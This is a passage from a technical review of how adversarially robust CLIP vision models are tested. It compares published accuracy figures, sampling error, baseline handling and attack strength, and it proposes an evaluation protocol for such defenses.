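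The temperature could have contributed to both weaknesses. Suppose there are 100 classes, and the cosines are 0.30 for the right class, 0.28 for the nearest wrong class and 0.20 for each of the other 98. With the usual temperature, which multiplies the cosines by 100, the nearest wrong class gets about 97% of the probability that goes to wrong classes, so the attack pushes the image toward it. Without the temperature, that class gets only about 1%, so the attack pushes the image away from the right class and toward the average of all 99 wrong ones, which is a poor way to cross the nearest boundary. Leaving out the temperature does, however, protect against vanishing gradients.

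Training without the temperature would also shrink the gradients that update the weights, which would fit the control model's small improvement on TinyImageNet. But printed formulas often leave out details that are in the code, and nobody has published a test of this explanation. Wang and colleagues have released their code, so someone could train both models with and without the temperature and run the same AutoAttack on all four.

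### The impossible PCAM figures

The supplementary material of Wang and colleagues confirms that the impossible clean accuracies for PCAM in their main paper come from a copying error. One supplementary table repeats the error, but another gives different PCAM figures for the same two models.

| Model | PCAM, clean, as first printed | PCAM, clean, in the other table | PCAM, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
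| TeCoA | 37.89 | 54.29 | 53.68 |
| PMG-AFT | 48.24 | 57.81 | 57.64 |

The other table's figures satisfy the consistency rule and fit the printed averages, so the error affects only two cells of the main table and doesn't change the paper's conclusions.

A second violation has a different cause. Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy on attacked PCAM images than on clean ones for two models trained and tested at 4/255. TeCoA gets 49.88% of clean images and 53.51% of attacked images right, while PMG-AFT gets 50.67% and 53.57%. These numbers match the printed averages, so they are not copying errors.

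The most likely explanation is that the clean and attacked tests used different images. If a model gives nearly every PCAM image the same label, its accuracy will be close to the share of images in the sample that have that label. In a random sample of 500 images from a balanced dataset, that share is often two or three percentage points away from 50%.

### How many images did they test?

If a tester picks n images at random and the model's accuracy on the full dataset is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

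$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 30% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so roughly one such measurement in 20 will be off by more than 2.8 points through chance alone.

Wang and colleagues don't say how many images they used, but every accuracy for Aircraft and DTD in their supplementary material is a multiple of 1/256, allowing for rounding, which suggests that they tested 256 images from each dataset. Yu and colleagues probably used all 3,333 Aircraft test images, because their figures for that dataset, apart from the averages over repeated runs, are multiples of 1/3,333.

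When a test uses 256 images, a few predictions can noticeably change the reported accuracy. Wang and colleagues report PMG-AFT's robust accuracy on Aircraft as 3.91% in one table and 1.56% in another, for what should be the same model and attack. Those figures correspond to ten and four correctly classified images.

Even for undefended CLIP, the reported clean accuracy differs between the main paper and the supplementary material. On EuroSAT it is 50.84% in one and 45.31% in the other, and on TinyImageNet it is 56.03% and 59.18%. Newly drawn samples would explain the differences.

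Chance does not explain the larger disagreements with Yu and colleagues. If undefended CLIP's true accuracy on Aircraft were 20.25%, accuracy measured on a random sample of 256 images would have a standard error of 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues report 8.70%, which is more than four standard errors lower. The gaps of 13 and 16 points under AutoAttack are averages over 16 datasets, so most of the sampling error cancels out.

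*Quality Text, Robust Vision* seems to mix sample sizes within one table. According to the paper, the PGD-10 tests used the full datasets. But 17 of the 18 accuracies for TeCoA, FARE and QT-AFT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 are multiples of 1/512, compared with only one of 12 for PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR. The first three models were probably tested on 512 images per dataset and the other two on the full datasets. FARE's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 70.90% in that table and 64.5% in the paper's main table, which uses 1,000 images.

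Small samples distort comparisons less when every model is tested on the same images, because an unusually hard sample lowers all the scores together. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on 60 of 1,000 images, and the reverse is true on 40. A leads by two percentage points, with a standard error of about one point. If the two models had been tested on separate samples of 1,000 images and scored around 30%, the standard error would have been about two points. Comparisons between papers rarely use the same images.

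### When two groups test the same weights

Comparing two groups' tests of the same weights helps show how much testing choices matter on their own. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* retests the ViT-L/14 weights of TeCoA and FARE that Schlarmann and colleagues published. Both papers used the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack at 4/255, on 1,000 images per dataset. The table shows averages, in percent, over the ten zero-shot datasets that appear in both papers.

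| Model | Clean, Schlarmann and colleagues | Clean, retest | Robust, Schlarmann and colleagues | Robust, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 49.8 | 47.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| FARE | 57.3 | 54.7 | 28.6 | 28.1 |

The robust accuracies agree to within about half a point, while those of two separately trained TeCoA models differ by 16 points. Training is therefore the most likely cause when papers disagree by that much. The clean accuracies differ by more than the robust ones, mainly on DTD and Cars, probably because the retest used simpler prompts.

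The agreement is more reassuring because the tests differed in other ways. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 images at their original size, while the retest enlarged them first. Enlarging the images gives the attacker more pixel values to adjust, so the retest's attack should be at least as strong.

The results don't clearly show that enlarging images lowers robust accuracy. TeCoA's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 21.5% at the original size and 19.8% after enlargement, as expected, but FARE's on CIFAR-10 is higher after enlargement (38.0%, compared with 34.6%). Both differences are within sampling error. A proper test would attack the same images at both sizes and change nothing else.

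Papers also differ in the numerical precision they use for attacks. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* warns that attacks in single precision are much stronger than those in half precision, and says that it used single precision throughout, unlike Schlarmann and colleagues. It gives no figures for the difference. If precision had a large effect on these two models, the retest should have found much lower robust accuracy, unless something else cancelled the effect. Other models may be more sensitive to precision, especially if their predictions are very confident and their gradients are close to zero.

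The two papers' results differ more on individual datasets than on average. FARE's robust accuracy on DTD is 17.3% in one paper and 12.7% in the other, and TeCoA's on Oxford Pets is 55.2% and 50.8%, so claims based on one dataset need more caution than claims based on ten.

### Retrained, borrowed and copied baselines

A baseline is an older method that researchers compare with their own. How impressive the new method looks can depend on how much work they put into the baseline.

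Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA with the settings they had chosen for FARE, then checked whether this put TeCoA at a disadvantage. The original TeCoA was trained for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with a two-step attack, and the retrained version for two epochs with a ten-step attack. All the models below are ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet at 1/255, and the zero-shot figures are averages over 13 datasets.

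| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 1/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 1/255 | Zero-shot, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, original weights | 54.6 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 38.2 | 27.1 |
| TeCoA, retrained | 70.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 38.2 | 26.6 |
| FARE | 62.1 | 32.9 | 60.5 | 38.0 | 20.1 |

On ImageNet, the retrained TeCoA scores 15.7 points higher than the original on clean images and 17.4 points higher under attack. On the zero-shot datasets, it gains 2.8 points of clean accuracy and no robustness. By retraining TeCoA, Schlarmann and colleagues reduced FARE's lead in zero-shot clean accuracy from 10.2 to 7.4 points. The remaining lead is more credible because it is measured against a stronger baseline. The results also show that a model can score much higher on its training dataset without becoming more robust on others.

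*Quality Text, Robust Vision* adopts these improved settings for TeCoA but runs PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR on ImageNet with the settings their developers chose for TinyImageNet. It acknowledges that this makes TGA-ZSR perform worse. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, TGA-ZSR averages 10.3% and PMG-AFT 23.6%, while Yu and colleagues found the two about equal at 1/255. TGA-ZSR's low score is weak evidence of how it would do on ImageNet after proper tuning. Cui and colleagues did tune PMG-AFT's learning rate for ImageNet, which removed most of their own method's lead in clean accuracy.

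*Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports TGA-ZSR's clean accuracy several times, and the figures conflict.

| TGA-ZSR, clean | Main table | Table for PGD-10 | Table for CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.4 | 70.22 | 69.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 15.1 | 79.56 | 78.6 |
| EuroSAT | 0.2 | 21.26 | 22.5 |
| Zero-shot average | 51.1 | 56.33 | 56.62 |

Random guessing would score about 10% on EuroSAT, so the 0.2% in the main table is probably an error. QT-AFT has the highest average clean accuracy in that table, at 51.6%, half a point above TGA-ZSR, but if the other two tables are right, TGA-ZSR is ahead by about five points. Either way, QT-AFT is more robust, with more than twice TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy.

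Copying a published result is the easiest way to include a baseline. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SAFT, seem to have done this for FARE. Averaged over the 15 datasets other than TinyImageNet, their figures for FARE are 58.68% on clean images and 17.88% under PGD-100, and Yu and colleagues' figures give the same averages to two decimal places. The other baselines the two papers share have different scores, so Zhang and colleagues must have trained or tested those again. Copying is harmless if the new method is tested the same way, but FARE's scores may come from a different test than the rest of the table.

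On those 15 datasets, Wang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 56.3% for PMG-AFT, Yu and colleagues report 45.2%, and Zhang and colleagues report 37.4%. A new method with a clean accuracy of 50% would score higher than PMG-AFT in two of these papers and lower in the third.

Test-time defenses don't require retraining CLIP, but papers can still test them with different settings. Xing and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 20.63% for TTC at 4/255, and Su and Balogh report 16.46%. Both used ViT-B/32 and static PGD attacks. But Xing and colleagues averaged over 16 datasets, while Su and Balogh averaged over six and gave TTC's counterattack half the budget, so the four-point difference isn't evidence that either group made a mistake.

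### An outside test of TGA-ZSR

Zhang and colleagues also tested TGA-ZSR, and their results help in judging whether its reported robustness is too high. They averaged the results over the same 15 datasets, at a perturbation size of 1/255.

| Source of the TGA-ZSR figures | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 55.1 | 40.6 | 29.6 (separately trained model) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 54.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |

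The clean accuracies differ by only half a point, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues tested the headline model or a close copy of it. But their model is nine points less accurate under an attack with the same name, budget and number of steps. On CIFAR-10 the gap is nearly 19 points (61.45% versus 42.61%).

The step size could explain the difference, because Yu and colleagues used steps as large as the whole perturbation budget. Or Zhang and colleagues may have retrained TGA-ZSR and got a less robust model with the same clean accuracy. If they instead tested the original weights, then those weights probably score about 29% under AutoAttack, and most of TGA-ZSR's lead over PMG-AFT under PGD came from a weak attack. Yu and colleagues have published their code, so anyone with a graphics card could check by attacking the same weights with both step sizes.

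## What would a sound test look like?

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing defenses in 2019, before any robust CLIP model existed. They based it on mistakes that had made earlier defenses look stronger than they were. They advise researchers to specify the attacker, attack the complete defense, and release their code and trained weights. Releasing code saves other testers a great deal of work. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested the defenses from one 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

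Carlini and colleagues also reject static tests, in which the attacker is unaware of the defense, as evidence of robustness. They see "no justification" for studying such an attacker and call resisting one a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner used this setting in 2017, but only to show that some defenses failed even there, and they later discouraged others from citing their paper to justify using it.

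Following the checklist doesn't guarantee a sound result. Carlini and colleagues call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defense could satisfy all of them. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the advice could report the wrong robustness. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defense, and designed AutoAttack to remove that step.

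### What RobustBench settles and what it leaves open

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows that result too. On ImageNet, they test every model on the same 5,000 images, and the list of those images is public.

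Using the same images matters more than using the same random seeds. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds, the results for each model had a standard deviation of at most 0.018 points. One of those models scored 25.31% on ImageNet, and the standard error of that score from sampling 5,000 images would be about 0.6 points.

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimization while classifying an image. Croce and colleagues argue that the excluded defenses often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack tests these defenses reliably. They admit that the restrictions could discourage some kinds of research and offer to lift them if a reliable standard test appears.

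Fine-tuned encoders such as FARE satisfy all three restrictions, but most test-time defenses don't. TTC and R-TPT use random draws and run an optimization for each image. DBD uses random views, some of which have no useful gradient. ATAC comes closest, because it uses five fixed views and runs no optimization.

RobustBench does not specify which datasets, class names or prompts to use for zero-shot models. The classifiers on its leaderboard have a fixed list of classes, whereas CLIP's classes depend on the text the tester supplies. RobustBench also lets each model use its own image resolution. A test of CLIP should fix the resolution at which the attacker alters the images, because the same encoder could otherwise score differently depending on whether CIFAR-10 images are attacked before or after they are enlarged.

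RobustBench also lacks undefended models for comparison, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy a robust model has lost. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds them. It finds that the newest robust models are closer to the clean accuracy of undefended models than early ones were, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

A high AutoAttack score doesn't prove robustness either. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network, trained for one epoch or less, in front of an already trained classifier. The combined model resisted gradient attacks unusually well, but only because its gradients had become misleading. Square, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, could still break some of these models. They then combined three of the models and picked one at random for each query,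 which defeated Square as well. One such defense scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack designed for it.

AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a random defense, but Boytsov and colleagues say the warning is easy to miss. It recommends a version of AutoAttack for random defenses, which contains only gradient attacks and so can fail on the same models.

### A protocol for robust CLIP models

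A sound test would combine this general guidance with rules for the choices that are specific to CLIP:

1. State what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and assume that the attacker knows the defense. Without a stated attacker, no experiment could refute the claim.
2. For a fixed encoder, run all four parts of AutoAttack with the same prompts as the classifier, because each part can fail on models that another part breaks.
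3. For a test-time defense, design an adaptive attack on the whole system, because a static attack ignores the defense and AutoAttack can fail on randomness and thresholds.
4. Measure clean and robust accuracy with the same weights, settings and images, so that both figures describe one system.
5. Publish the prompts, class names, image resolution and list of test images, because each can change the score while the weights stay the same.
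6. Give the accuracy on each dataset beside the score for always predicting the most common class, because an average can hide a model that ignores the image.
7. Retrain older methods and tune them as carefully as the new one, because a poorly tuned rival makes any new method look good.
8. Test each model at several budgets and report the sampling error, because rankings can change with the budget and small leads can arise by chance.

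PCAM has only two classes, so the targeted DLR loss doesn't work on it. A tester could use the plain difference between the two class scores instead. The paper should report this change so that readers know "AutoAttack" means something different on that dataset.

Comparisons with older defenses should also use the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense first reported to have 99% robust accuracy, which later work reduced to 80%. Later papers should report 80%, because the original result was wrong.

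The adaptive attack is the hardest part to standardize. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that a convincing claim of improved robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation, but developers have little incentive to break their own work. A weak adaptive attack can be as misleading as a static one. Publishing the attack's code helps because other researchers can then improve it. However, researchers don't re-evaluate existing defenses often enough. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper doing so for every ten that proposed new defenses.

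For defenses that use randomness, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random draws first. If the attack still fails, the tester should check for a flaw in the attack before concluding that the defense works. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and measure how much the success rate falls. This would suit TTC and R-TPT, where it's otherwise hard to tell whether an attack failed because of the randomness or because of a programming error.

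### Checks that expose a weak attack

Several checks can show that an attack is too weak, but none can prove that it is strong enough. The four below come mostly from Carlini and colleagues.

| Expected result | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows | The attack is faulty, or the model gives every image the same label |
| Extra attack steps never raise accuracy, and doubling them barely lowers it | If accuracy rises, the attack is unstable; if it keeps falling, the attack stopped too early |
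| A gradient-free attack fools fewer images than a gradient attack | The model's gradients are misleading, or the gradient attack is badly tuned |
| Robust accuracy is no higher than clean accuracy | The images differ, someone copied a figure wrongly, or the attack reveals the correct label |

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) applied checks of this kind to CIFAR-10 classifiers. It ran PGD for 25 steps, with and without a limit on the perturbation. The gradient-free attack was SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs for slightly different images. The table shows accuracies in percent for four of the classifiers.

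| Classifier | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD at 8/255 | 66.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |

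The adversarially trained classifier behaves as it should. Its accuracy drops quickly as the attack budget grows, SPSA is weaker than PGD, and AutoAttack finds only slightly less robustness than PGD.

Adversarial Interpolation fails the budget check, because its accuracy is still 4% when PGD can change the image without limit. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers its accuracy by only 3.5 points, which is another warning sign. AutoAttack confirms the problem by lowering its accuracy at 8/255 from 73.5% to 39.0%.

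A model can pass these checks and still be less robust than PGD suggests. Feature Scatter's accuracy falls to zero when the perturbation size is unlimited, but PGD overstates its robustness at 8/255 by at least 28.5 points. With gradient clipping, the classifier passes both the unlimited test and the comparison with SPSA, but its accuracy falls from 11.5% under PGD to zero under AutoAttack.

The most obvious failure in Gomes's tests came from a classifier trained against FGSM, a single-step attack, at 16/255. Its accuracy rose with the perturbation budget, from 71.0% on clean images to 77.0% under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, but fell to zero under PGD.

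AutoAttack has one of these checks built in. It warns when Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. In a test of 1,000 images, the warning appears if Square breaks at least three images that the gradient attacks did not. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of Xiao's classifier, which had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Running Square 30 times from different starting points, instead of once, lowered its accuracy to 7.40%.

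If a CLIP model's accuracy stays above zero at a large budget, the attack may be weak, or the model may be giving every image the same label, as FARE trained at 4/255 probably does on PCAM. A tester should count the predicted labels before concluding that the attack is weak.

Checking whether an attack used enough steps is simple, but the check itself has to run long enough. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The test should therefore run until the attack stops improving, rather than stop at a limit imposed on the attacker.

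### What a strong attack costs

The compute an attack needs depends mainly on how often it runs the image encoder. A forward pass computes the image's embedding, and a backward pass computes the gradient. PGD and APGD need about one of each per step. The text embeddings add almost no compute, because CLIP computes them once per dataset.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested 1,000 images from each of 14 datasets, including ImageNet, for a total of 14,000. Running PGD-10 on all of them would take 14,000 × 10 = 140,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. Two 100-step APGD runs, one with cross-entropy and one with the DLR loss toward a single wrong class, would take 14,000 × 200 = 2.8 million of each, 20 times as many as PGD-10.

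The tester can save much of this computation by attacking only images that the model still classifies correctly. This doesn't change the final score, because an image counts as broken once any attack succeeds. The published accuracies of FARE trained at 4/255 imply that it would classify about 8,650 of the 14,000 clean images correctly, and that about 4,550 would withstand both APGD attacks. The cross-entropy run needs to attack only those 8,650 or so images, and the DLR run only the ones still classified correctly after it, between 4,550 and 8,650. The total is 1.3 to 1.7 million forward passes and as many backward passes, a saving of 38% to 53%.

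Less robust models take less compute to test. The cross-entropy attack would succeed on nearly every input to undefended CLIP, leaving very few for the DLR attack to run on.

Even without this saving, testing takes much less compute than training. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder for two epochs on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, with a ten-step attack on every image. The attacks alone took about 25.6 million forward passes and as many backward passes, roughly nine times as many as the two APGD runs on all 14,000 images. Anyone with enough compute to train such a model also has enough to test it with more than PGD-10.

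The full AutoAttack takes more compute, mainly because of Square. Up to 5,000 queries for each of the 4,550 remaining images would add as many as 23 million forward passes. A tester with limited compute could first run Square on a random sample of those images. If Square broke none of 300 sampled images, it would probably break fewer than 1% of the rest, and the check would take 1.5 million forward passes.

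Shorter attacks are useful for preliminary comparisons, such as choosing training settings. When Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers using APGD with only three target classes and 20 steps for each, the results differed from the full evaluation by less than half a point on average. Those classifiers had mostly been trained against strong attacks, so the shortcut could be less accurate for a new defense.

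### How five defenses measure up

The table compares the published tests of five defenses with the main requirements. Each mark describes how the developers tested the defense, not how robust it is.

| Requirement | FARE | TGA-ZSR | AGFT | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the whole system | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Partly met: only in a separate test |
| AutoAttack, or an adaptive attack on a test-time defense | Partly met: two of AutoAttack's four parts | Partly met: on a separately trained model | Met | Not met: a formula but no results | Partly met: only ten steps |
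| Clean and robust accuracy come from the same system | Met | Partly met: not for AutoAttack | Met | Met | Met |
| Several test budgets for the same system | Met | Met, with PGD | Partly met: the training budget changes too | Partly met: the defense's settings change too | Partly met: static attacks only |
| Average robust accuracy is no higher than clean accuracy | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not met |

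The papers describe their test inputs in varying detail. Schlarmann and colleagues state the resolution for every dataset and base their evaluation on CLIP_benchmark, a public tool, but they don't list their prompt templates in the paper. Xing and colleagues give "a photo of [CLASS]" as the usual template for TTC and use CLIP's own image preprocessing throughout. Yu and colleagues state neither the template nor the resolution for TGA-ZSR, although their public code may include both.

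The results tables for FARE and TGA-ZSR give the accuracy on each dataset but not the score for always predicting the same class. A row with that score would have alerted readers to FARE's result on PCAM. Yu and colleagues report standard deviations for TGA-ZSR but not for the methods they compare it with. Schlarmann and colleagues give no error estimates for their accuracies, but they state how many images they attacked, so readers can calculate the sampling error.

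Counting the marks is a poor way to rank these papers. TTC passes the comparison of clean and robust accuracy, and ATAC fails it. But Su and Balogh investigated that failure and published adaptive attacks on both defenses, so readers know much more about how ATAC can fail than they could learn about TTC from its original paper.
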